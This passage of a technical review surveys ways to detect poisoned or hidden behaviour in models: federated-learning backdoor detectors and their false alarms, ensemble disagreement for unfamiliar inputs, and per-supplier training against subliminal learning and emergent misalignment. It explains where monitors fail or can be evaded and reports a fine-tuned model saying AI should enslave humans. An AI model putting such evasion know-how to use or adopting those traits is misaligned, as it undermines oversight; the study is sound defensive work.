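In the main comparison, the AUC for detecting backdoors was about 0.75 to 0.9. It settled near 0.55 for Flanders, a detector that looks for odd changes over time, and between 0.65 and 0.7 for a check for unusually large updates. The Flanders tested was a simplified version that compressed each update to 128 numbers and filled in a device's missed rounds with its previous update, so the original might have done better.

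AUCs were lower in a separate comparison of attacks. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.7 for backdoors. For attackers who magnify their updates, it peaked around 0.8 and then fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. For *slow drift*, a small push repeated every round, it was 0.3 to 0.45, which is below chance. According to the formula, attackers who send nearly identical small updates could produce this result, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

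Another test, with five malicious devices and a fifth of all devices taking part in each round, suggests the opposite. With three copies, the server quarantined copies only under slow drift. This happened in one of three runs, and the server quarantined two of the three copies. The paper lists divergences as high as 99 for that case. Its printed measure of parameter divergence divides the squared distance between two copies by the average of their squared lengths, which can't exceed 4, so the logged numbers must come from a different calculation.

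The monitor usually raised its first alarm almost immediately, but Behfar and Mortier report no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every round would be just as fast. The variety of the text affects how much honest updates differ, and therefore how many false alarms to expect, and real phones hold far more varied text than ten sentence starters. This weakens Behfar and Mortier's argument that simple sentence starters are good enough because the detectors examine only the geometry of the updates. They also did not fully test attackers who know about the monitor and could try to keep their updates small and consistent.

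### A threshold that three copies may never reach

The parameter alarm goes off when the distance between two copies exceeds the average of that round's distances by some multiple of their standard deviation. The paper doesn't give the multiple, and with three copies most conventional choices would prevent the alarm from ever going off.

With only three copies of a model, an alarm set at two or three standard deviations from the mean pairwise distance can never go off, however severe the attack. Three copies have three pairwise distances. If each is expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below their mean, the three numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 3. If one of them is z, the other two add up to −z, so their squares total at least z²/2. Hence z² + z²/2 ≤ 3, and z is at most √2, or about 1.41.

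The limit is lower still when one copy differs from the rest, which is the case the alarm is meant to catch. Suppose copies A and B are 1 unit apart and copy C is 5 units from both. The distances are 1, 5 and 5, and the two large ones are only 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. With k copies, one of them far from all the others and the rest equally close together, the large distances are √((k − 2)/2) standard deviations above the mean. Reaching two standard deviations therefore takes 10 copies, and reaching three takes 20.

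The alarm also does not match the formula. Because the grouping is random, poisoning raises the expected distance between every pair of copies equally. If all three distances double, their mean and standard deviation double too, so the alarm is no closer to going off. An operator would have to compare the distances with those from earlier clean rounds.

A second alarm avoids these limits by comparing each copy's loss on the test prompts with its own recent average. It may have produced some of the detections.

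### False alarms from honest differences

In the formula, all honest devices have the same average update g, and random grouping averages out their individual differences. If phones in Brazil train one copy and phones in Japan train another instead, the honest averages g₁ and g₂ differ, which adds η²‖g₁ − g₂‖² to the expected squared distance. This term doesn't depend on n, so larger groups don't reduce it.

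Skewed grouping also keeps honest devices from diluting an attack. If every device in the Brazilian group is malicious and the Japanese group is clean, one copy receives the full push b, and the term becomes η²‖g₁ + b − g₂‖². But the attack stands out only if b is large compared with the harmless difference between the groups, which grows as the slices are made more different.

Recent studies have measured this effect on the updates of individual devices. They usually set the skew with a number α, where a lower α gives each device a more uneven mix of classes. At α = 0.1, one or two classes make up most of the data on many devices.

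In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) trained a digit classifier on 50 simulated devices, ten of which relabelled every digit as the next one up. The server rejected an update if it hurt accuracy on 1,000 test images far more than the other updates did, or if its direction and size differed too much from theirs. It measured the accuracy effects against a median, which a single extreme value can't inflate the way it can inflate a standard deviation.

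At α = 0.5, the server rejected 9.7% of honest updates. It rejected 10.1% when there were no attackers, so the attack did not cause these false alarms. At α = 0.1, it rejected 23.1% of honest updates, and about half of all rejected updates were honest.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares seven detectors at three levels of skew, with one attacker among the ten devices in each round. In the paper's own method, the server plants a harmless backdoor in the model before sending it out. A device that trains in a backdoor of its own tends to erase the planted one, so the server flags any device whose returned model has lost it, without comparing devices with one another. FLAME, an older detector, groups similar updates and discards the outliers.

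| Detector and dataset | Change in α | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Joshi, handwritten digits | 0.5 to 0.1 | 95.8% to 88.6% | 9.7% to 23.1% |
| Coward, handwritten characters | 0.9 to 0.3 | 98% to 98% | 1.6% to 8.3% |
| Coward, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 to 0.3 | 99% to 99% | 3.9% to 9.6% |
| FLAME, handwritten characters | 0.9 to 0.3 | 100% to 9% | 22.0% to 32.1% |
| FLAME, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 to 0.3 | 99% to 62% | 33.4% to 37.5% |

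On handwritten characters, FLAME's false alarm rates are almost exactly what a detector would get by discarding three of the ten devices every round. Such a detector would discard two of the nine honest devices (22%) when it caught the attacker and three (33%) when it missed. Skew therefore affected FLAME mainly by making it miss the attacker. Li and colleagues found that the attacker's updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest devices, while honest devices with large, variable updates were the most likely to be flagged.

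*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in tests with 20 devices, four of them malicious, at α = 0.5. FLAME flagged 31% to 32% of honest devices on all four datasets, which matches discarding the four attackers and five of the 16 honest devices. Discarding honest devices also appears to reduce accuracy more when the data is skewed, because an excluded device may hold data that few others have. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's model was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than one made by plain averaging when the devices had similar data, and 6.8 points less accurate when the data was skewed. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the loss grew only from 11.5 to 13 points. Some of the loss comes from noise that FLAME adds to the model.

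Better detectors can avoid many of these errors. Abacha and colleagues kept false alarms between 1.1% and 9.1% by examining only the layers where the updates disagreed most and by scoring each device over many rounds. However, all 20 devices took part in every round, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the devices with sparse histories that Behfar and Mortier had in mind.

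*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on moderately skewed data with no attackers. On CIFAR-10, FLAME flagged 43% of the honest devices, while another detector, DeepSight, flagged none. These results need some caution because the paper also reports that one version of its own method cleared 94% of honest devices, although that version by design rejects about half of them each round.

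Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *TinyGuard*, compared summary statistics of each device's update, such as its size and how its changes are spread over the layers. They reported that about 80% of the devices they flagged were malicious, even at α = 0.1. Several of the attacks they tested, including magnified updates and random noise, strongly alter those statistics. The 80% figure also depends on how common attackers are. If a fifth of devices were malicious and the detector caught them all, that figure would mean it also flagged 6.25% of honest devices. At that rate, if only 1% of devices were malicious, about six of every seven alarms would be false.

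A server can also limit the influence of suspicious updates without rejecting them. In Shrestha and Joshi's experiment at α = 0.1, giving low-scoring updates less weight produced a model about 96.5% accurate, compared with 95.3% when the server rejected them and 79.6% with plain averaging. The weighted average included every malicious update, but it also kept the data from honest devices that the alarm would have excluded.

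## Classifiers trained with different classes or labels to expose unfamiliar inputs

For the federated servers, harmless differences between devices caused false alarms. A monitor that looks for out-of-distribution inputs relies on similarly harmless disagreement between networks. A network trained only on handwritten digits has to label a photograph of a bus as some digit, sometimes with high confidence. If several networks output different digits, the system can abstain. This works only if the networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which depends largely on what makes the networks differ.

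### Networks that differ only in their random seeds

The usual baseline is the seed method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who recommend about five networks and average their probabilities. They score an input by the *entropy* of that average,

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) · log₂ p̄(c),

where p̄(c) is the average probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when every class is equally likely. Two equally likely classes give an entropy of 1 bit.

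High entropy can have two causes. Suppose two networks have to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. If each gives both animals 50%, the average is 50–50 and the entropy is 1 bit. If one gives 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, the average and the entropy are the same, but now each network is confident and they contradict each other. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks separates the two cases:

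disagreement = H(p̄) − average of H(p₁), H(p₂), …

This quantity is the *mutual information*. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for the two unsure networks and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the two confident ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of each network's divergence from the average, which equals the mutual information times the number of networks.

Researchers tested the entropy score on classes missing from the training data. They showed letters to networks trained on digits, photographs of objects to networks trained on house numbers, and ImageNet pictures of things other than dogs to networks trained on dogs. Entropy was higher on the unfamiliar images, and the gap widened as they added networks. The digit networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

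Bagging, which leaves each network with fewer distinct examples, made the results worse, and disjoint slices would leave each network with far fewer still. But changing only the random seed provides limited variety. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that groups of networks that differ only in their seeds capture the uncertainty caused by randomness in training. That appears to be the largest part of a network's uncertainty about what it has learned, but it leaves out other sources, such as having too little data.

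### Holding out different classes from each classifier

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, deliberately trained classifiers to differ. They divided the training classes into five random groups and trained five classifiers, each to recognise the classes in four groups and to be unsure about images from the remaining group. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, each classifier recognised 80 and treated the other 20 as unfamiliar. All five trained on all the images and differed only in which ones they treated as unfamiliar.

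The training loss has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy on the 80 classes + β · max( m + H_in − H_out, 0 )

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. H_in is the classifier's average entropy on the 80 classes, and H_out is its average entropy on the 20 it should treat as unfamiliar. The margin m was 0.4, and β sets the weight of the second part. If H_in is 0.3 and H_out is 0.5, the second part is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, and training widens the gap between them. Once H_out exceeds H_in by 0.4, the second part is zero.

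When Vyas and colleagues rewarded the classifiers for making the gap as wide as possible, without a margin, the classifiers overfitted. Their AUC on a set of unfamiliar scenes was 0.88, compared with 0.96 when the margin was used. Giving the held-out images an extra label of their own produced an AUC of 0.69.

The system scores a new image by subtracting each classifier's entropy from its highest probability and averaging the results over the five classifiers. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar. Vyas and colleagues also borrowed two adjustments from ODIN, a detector that uses a single network. One divides the network's raw scores by 1,000 before turning them into probabilities. The other changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, which affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones.

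This score measures shared uncertainty. A score based on disagreement would flag familiar images instead of unfamiliar ones, because a familiar image belongs to a class that four of the classifiers recognise and the fifth does not. An unfamiliar image should leave all five unsure. If the highest probabilities for a familiar image are 95% from four classifiers and 20% from the fifth, the average is 80%. If all five give 30% for an unfamiliar image, they agree closely, but the average is only 30%.

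The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method detected at a false alarm rate of 5%, for networks trained on CIFAR-100. DenseNet and Wide ResNet are standard network designs.

| Network and unfamiliar images | ODIN | Held-out classes, main result | Held-out classes, average of five random groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, objects (TinyImageNet) | 55.7% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| DenseNet, scenes (LSUN) | 56.0% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
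| DenseNet, uniform noise | 99.5% | 20.3% | 61.2% |
| DenseNet, Gaussian noise | 99.8% | 61.5% | 17.8% |
| Wide ResNet, objects (TinyImageNet) | 44.1% | 75.5% | 70.2% |
| Wide ResNet, scenes (LSUN) | 43.5% | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Wide ResNet, uniform noise | 99.9% | 0.1% | 52.3% |
| Wide ResNet, Gaussian noise | 99.0% | 1.7% | 32.5% |

The averages in the last column are a fairer guide than the main results, which were better than average for every set of photographs. The method still clearly beat ODIN on photographs. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected more than 95% of them on average.

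The method could fail almost completely on random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, and results varied greatly with how the classes were grouped. The Wide ResNet's AUC for Gaussian noise was 0.93, but it detected only 1.7% of the noise images at a 5% false alarm rate. Vyas and colleagues tuned their settings on iSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The LSUN test images also show scenes, so this tuning may partly explain the good results on them.

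A classifier's held-out classes also don't need to be carefully chosen. Random groups worked better than groups balanced by hand to contain a similar mix of subjects, with detection rates on iSUN of 77% and 60% respectively. Perhaps the balanced groups made the task too hard, since each held-out class then closely resembled some of the classes the classifier had to recognise.

It is less clear how much using a group of classifiers contributed. Detection on iSUN fell from 77% to 46% without the pixel adjustment, which a single network can also use. Vyas and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10 and 20 classifiers and found no steady improvement beyond five, but they did not report results for a single classifier trained with their loss.

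### Giving each classifier a different false label

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, designed a group of classifiers whose disagreement signals an unfamiliar input. Their example is a hospital that has a classifier for known lung diseases and wants to detect a new disease. Each week it collects a batch of unlabelled X-rays, some of which may show the new disease.

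Suppose the known classes are healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The hospital makes three copies of its classifier and continues training each on the original labelled X-rays plus the new batch. It labels every X-ray in the batch "healthy" for the first copy, "pneumonia" for the second and "tuberculosis" for the third.

Most of these labels are false, but the copies learn some false labels faster than others. A tuberculosis X-ray in the batch resembles many X-rays in the original data that are correctly labelled "tuberculosis", so the first copy takes a long time to learn to call it healthy. The original data has no correctly labelled X-rays of the new disease to counter the false labels, so the first copy soon learns to call those X-rays healthy, while the second calls them pneumonia and the third tuberculosis.

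The hospital must therefore stop training after the copies have learned the labels for the new disease but before they learn the false labels for the known ones. It can find that point with a separate set of labelled X-rays of known diseases, because a copy's accuracy on this set falls as it starts to learn the false labels. In one test with images of house numbers, accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data. If training continues too long, the copies disagree about familiar images as well, and false alarms rise.

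Țifrea and colleagues proved that a suitable stopping point exists for a simple two-layer network. The proof assumes that the images form well-separated clusters of similar size and that only a small share of each familiar cluster has false labels. In their experiments, the method also worked when the unfamiliar groups were much smaller than the familiar classes.

The score is the average distance between the probabilities of each pair of copies,

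distance = ½ · Σ | p₁(c) − p₂(c) |,

where the sum runs over the classes. On an X-ray of the new disease, suppose each copy gives 90% to its own false label and 5% to each of the other two. The distance for any pair is ½ × (0.85 + 0.85 + 0) = 0.85, so the score is 0.85. On a tuberculosis X-ray that all three copies classify alike, it is close to 0.

Averaging the probabilities first, as the seed method does, would discard much of this information. Across six tests with five copies, the mean AUC was 0.94 with pairwise distances and 0.77 with the entropy of the averaged probabilities. For groups that differed only in their seeds, the two measures performed about equally (0.86 and 0.87), because those networks were too similar for their differences to be informative.

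The next table compares three methods. The middle one is a single classifier trained to separate the original data from the new batch, also with early stopping. It uses the same unlabelled images but doesn't measure disagreement among a group of classifiers. Each cell gives the AUC, then the false alarm rate at a threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar images.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Five networks, different seeds | Single classifier using the batch | Three networks, different false labels |
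|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, then CIFAR-10 | 0.97, 12% | 1.00, 0% | 0.99, 2% |
| CIFAR-10, then house numbers | 0.92, 22% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| CIFAR-100, then house numbers | 0.84, 52% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| House numbers 0–4, then 5–9 | 0.92, 31% | 0.81, 60% | 0.95, 27% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes, then the other five | 0.80, 61% | 0.85, 57% | 0.89, 43% |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes, then the other fifty | 0.78, 65% | 0.66, 87% | 0.81, 59% |

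When the unfamiliar images look very different, the batch alone is enough to detect them, and disagreement adds nothing. Disagreement helps in the last three rows, where the new classes resemble the old ones. A new disease on a familiar kind of X-ray is one such case. On a benchmark of medical images, the method reached an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative.

The false alarm rates in the harder tests are still high. Suppose 40 X-rays in a batch of 1,000 show a new disease. At the rates measured for the two halves of CIFAR-10, the system would flag 38 of the 40, along with about 413 of the 960 ordinary X-rays. A hospital with few doctors would probably choose a threshold that flags fewer X-rays and miss more of the new cases.

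The method also needs several examples of whatever is new in the batch, because a single strange X-ray gives the copies too little to learn from. In the main tests, half of the 10,000 unlabelled images were unfamiliar, but the method still performed well across a broad range of proportions. The system can't judge each image as it arrives, because the copies have to train on the batch first. This training takes about five minutes on two graphics cards, which is fast enough for a weekly check but not for a service answering requests in real time.

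### When the label and the background always coincide

The classifiers in these tests had learned their known classes well, and only the new classes were in doubt. Training data can also leave it unclear what defines a known class. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can separate the two perfectly using either the animal or the ground.

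| Photograph | In the training data | Answer based on the background | Answer based on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on grass | No | Cow | Camel |

No test on photographs like the training data can distinguish the two rules. Training several networks with different seeds usually doesn't reveal the problem either, because training favours the simpler rule and they all tend to learn it. If the rule based on background is simpler, every network will label a cow on sand as a camel, and their agreement will make the answer look certain. Training each network on a different slice of the data would not help, since cows stand on grass in every slice.

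Lee and colleagues separate the rules with a method called DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, called *heads*, that share the earlier layers. Every head has to classify the labelled photographs correctly. The method also penalises the heads for giving related answers on unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's.

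Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain the four combinations in equal numbers. If both heads use the background, each head's answer predicts the other's perfectly and the penalty is 1 bit. If one uses the background and the other the animal, the four possible pairs of answers are equally common, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other and the penalty is 0. The method penalises dependence instead of rewarding disagreement because the second head could disagree every time by reversing the first head's answers, even though both would still depend on the background. The penalty would then be 1 bit again.

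After training, the heads agree on cows on grass and disagree on cows on sand. The disagreement shows that the training data didn't determine how to classify cows on sand, but not which answer the developer wanted. Someone has to label a few of the disputed photographs and keep the head that classifies them correctly. One labeled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough in this example, though Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default.

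They tested the method on photographs of water birds and land birds, altered so that every water bird in the labelled data appeared over water and every land bird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate. Two ordinary networks with different seeds scored 34.8%, and picking the better of the two with the same labelling step raised this only to 36.0%, because they had learned nearly the same thing.

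Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second also has to fit the labelled data, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images of a different kind. For two classes, the penalty is

−ln( p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow) ),

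where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. Suppose the first network gives a cow on sand a 90% chance of being a camel. If the second does the same, the penalty is −ln(0.18), or 1.71. If the second gives 90% to cow, the penalty falls to −ln(0.82), or 0.20. To keep the penalty low on such photographs and still get the training data right, the second network has to look at the animal.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for the simplest case, with two features that predict the label equally well. If the first network uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data contain the feature combinations missing from training, the second network will use only the other. In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour during training and a random colour during testing. A standard network was 12.3% accurate, little better than guessing among ten digits. The better of two D-BAT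 networks reached 90.2%.

The group's low confidence was also a useful sign that an image came from a new class. Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT to train four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, with images from the other five as unlabelled data, then tested them on images from CIFAR-100. Most of the D-BAT networks' top probabilities were below 70%, while networks that differed only in their seeds often gave an answer more than 90% probability. On familiar images, the D-BAT group's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the seed group. The comparison does not include a false alarm rate for familiar images.

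Both methods depend on what the unlabelled data contains. If the unlabelled photographs also showed cows only on grass and camels only on sand, they would not help the networks separate the rules. Training can also fail if the unlabelled data is too easy to tell apart from the labelled data. If the labelled photographs were in colour and the unlabelled ones in black and white, the second D-BAT network could use the background in the colour photographs and reverse its answers in the black-and-white ones. It would satisfy the training objective without learning anything about animals.

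The choice of unlabelled data mattered in the experiments too. One task paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit was the misleading shortcut. D-BAT was 73.3% accurate when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images. When the photographs in the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats, it was 58.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

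A developer looking for hidden behaviour could use these methods to investigate a suspected shortcut. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. On unlabelled X-rays of untreated patients, a head that relies on the drain could disagree with one that relies on the lung. The developer doesn't have to know about the drain in advance but needs X-rays in which the disease or the drain appears without the other.

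### Whether one larger network would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger single network can provide the benefits usually credited to a group of networks. They don't dispute that a group is better than one of its members, but they claim that disagreement between members adds little once the comparison accounts for how unsure each member already is.

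They measure a network's uncertainty as 1 − Σ p(c)², which is 0 when one class has all the probability. With this measure, the group's uncertainty divides exactly into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

For the two networks, one of which gave 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, this is 0.50 = 0.48 + 0.02. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones even when the members are equally unsure about both.

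Abe and colleagues checked this with ten groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three groups trained on ImageNet. They used test images that had the same classes as the training data but came from other sources or had added blur, fog and similar effects. Overall, the networks disagreed more on these images than on familiar ones. But among images with the same average uncertainty across the individual networks, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds, differing by at most a few percentage points. Disagreement would therefore have added almost no information to a monitor that already measured the individual networks' uncertainty.

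They then compared a group of four networks with a single larger network that performed equally well. For each image, they measured how much the group and the larger network each improved on one small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so the group and the larger network mostly helped with the same images. Across a much larger collection of networks, groups and single networks with the same accuracy on familiar images also had almost the same accuracy on altered images, even when the groups mixed different network designs.

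This evidence is strong for groups whose members differ by seed or design, but it has little bearing on deliberately divided groups. All the test images belonged to known classes, and no group was trained to make its members differ. In the cow and camel example, a larger network could still learn to use the background, and its confidence about a cow on sand would not reveal the error.

Țifrea and colleagues provide some evidence that size and pretraining help a single network detect new classes when those classes resemble the pretraining images. Large networks pretrained on ImageNet did well at detecting new classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to ImageNet's, but poorly on new classes of house numbers, clothing and X-rays.

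Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that a group can be more practical, because training several copies of a known network is simple, whereas finding a single network that performs as well can be difficult. They tested only large neural networks and expect that groups of weaker learners may behave differently.

Larger networks might also disagree less with one another. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates the effect with random forests, each of which averages many decision trees. As the forests gain more trees, their averages converge and they give increasingly similar answers. The paper argues that large neural networks may behave like such averages. If so, they could disagree less as they grow, even on inputs that remain unfamiliar.

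### Disagreement and single-network detectors in 2025 and 2026

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a broader objection that applies to both single networks and groups. A classifier estimates which known class an input belongs to, not whether it belongs to any of them. It may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat even though it was trained on cats. A classifier trained on cats and trucks may also confidently call a dog a cat, because it could learn to tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

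They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs from its internal features. The AUC was 0.54, barely above chance. In their view, larger networks and groups of networks do not remove the problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, similarly recommends treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than a complete measure of abnormality.

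A group of networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single network. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compares a method that uses one trained network with several that use groups, on five sets of unfamiliar images. The single network's detection scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. The best method with five networks scored 0.88 to 0.94, and with ten networks it scored 0.89 to 0.95. Going from one network to five raised the score by 0.03 to 0.06 on each set but took roughly five times the training compute, and going from five to ten added about 0.01 or less. One method with five Bayesian neural networks did worse than the single network.

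A stronger single-network detector might close that gap. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests different detectors on one trained network. The simplest uses only the network's highest class probability, while ViM also uses its internal features.

| Detector, using one network | Average AUC, trained on CIFAR-10 | Average AUC, trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.922 | 0.756 |
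| ViM | 0.966 | 0.910 |
| Several detectors combined | 0.969 | 0.925 |

The "ensemble" in that paper's title is a combination of detectors, not several networks. The two studies used different networks and test images, so their scores can't be compared to tell whether ViM would beat five networks. But they show that the choice of detector can matter more than the number of networks. On CIFAR-100, replacing the highest probability with ViM raised the AUC by 15 points without any new training.

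How well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on how it measures disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that, of three measures tested on networks trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information detected unfamiliar images best. A measure that compares only the networks' top answers is weaker because it is 0 whenever those answers match, even if one network is 99% sure and another 40%. The paper cautions that the ranking may change with the kind of unfamiliar input. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found mutual information more informative than entropy for detecting unfamiliar images. In a single run with networks trained on CIFAR-100, mutual information was about three times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones.

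Groups of models that use less compute may lose the variety that makes their disagreement useful. BatchEnsemble approximates a group by making small changes to one network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that its uncertainty was closer to that of a single network than to that of a group of separately trained networks.

### Disagreement between language models

The measurement is harder with language models because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes an adaptation of the entropy score called *semantic entropy*. Researchers sample several answers to the same question, use another model to group those that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

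Semantic entropy computed on a single model can miss a confident mistake. Suppose that when asked for the capital of Australia, one model always answers "Sydney" and another always answers "Canberra". Each model has a semantic entropy of 0, but their pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit. *CoE* (2026) proposes a measure for groups of language models to cover this case.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers. It measured how similar a model's repeated answers were to one another and to the other models' answers. The disagreement score is the first similarity minus the second. If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the other models' answers, the score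 is 0.55.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that models disagreed more on wrong answers precisely when the individual models seemed sure. Adding this disagreement to each model's own uncertainty ranked answers by reliability better than that uncertainty alone, and it helped the system decide when to abstain. Abe and colleagues, who were looking for altered images rather than wrong answers, found that disagreement between image classifiers added almost nothing once they knew how unsure the individual classifiers were.

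The method needs only the models' output text, so an operator can use it without access to their parameters or training data. It can't detect a mistake that all the models share, such as all five answering "Sydney". A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a question is unfamiliar, since models can disagree about a common question that one of them has learned wrongly.

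## Language models fine-tuned on datasets from separate sources

Hamidieh and colleagues compared finished language models whose training data they did not choose. A developer who buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers can set up the comparison in advance by training one sub-model on each supplier's data. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) uses such a group of sub-models to decide what a final model should learn. Its method, *Multi-Source Consensus Distillation*, keeps what the sub-models have in common and drops what only one of them learned. The method is meant for harmful effects that nobody can find by reading the data, and it was motivated by two such effects, both of which can arise by accident.

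### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a trait from text unrelated to it. For example, Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to pass on a habit of answering in German. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a teacher model writes the lists with an instruction saying that it loves cats. A student model trains on 10,000 of these lists without the instruction, and then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

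Filtering can't remove references to cats from such data, because it contains none. More serious traits can transfer the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that student models inherited a teacher's tendency to give harmful answers even when they trained on harmless prompts. The transfer seems to depend on a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

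Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, traced it to a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the argument that a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher moves towards the teacher when trained on the teacher's output, whatever that output is about. An experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026) fits this. After training on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher that had learned to count letters, a student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points better at the task. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

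Tang and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's hidden trait without sharing its base model, but that the effect is much stronger when the base is shared. In small models trained on number lists, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did, with a median rise of 35.3 points. When the base models differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Some hidden traits pass between different base models more easily. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that carefully selected subsets of ordinary preference data made four unrelated models more sycophantic or misaligned.

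The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues gave a student model a preference for wolves while training it with a standard opening instruction. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time with that instruction but only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer that way in a smaller model. Narang and colleagues train all their sub-models with LoRA, the method for which the effect is best established.

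### Narrow training with broad effects

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on data that is visibly bad in one narrow respect becomes misaligned more broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

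Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in each example asked for insecure code, say for a class on security, so the flaws in the code alone do not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the answers seem to imply. Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data. Askin and colleagues found that the misalignment spreads more readily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject, so a model trained on bad medical advice is a greater risk as a financial adviser than as a summariser of medical papers.

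Betley and colleagues cite a study in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. The share of bad examples mattered there, whereas the number mattered for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Suppose four suppliers each provided the same amount of code, and one provided only insecure code. A model trained on the pooled data might behave well, because only 25% of its examples would be insecure. But all the examples would be insecure for a sub-model trained on that supplier alone, so slicing by source would reveal a problem that the pooled model didn't show.

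### From several suppliers to one student

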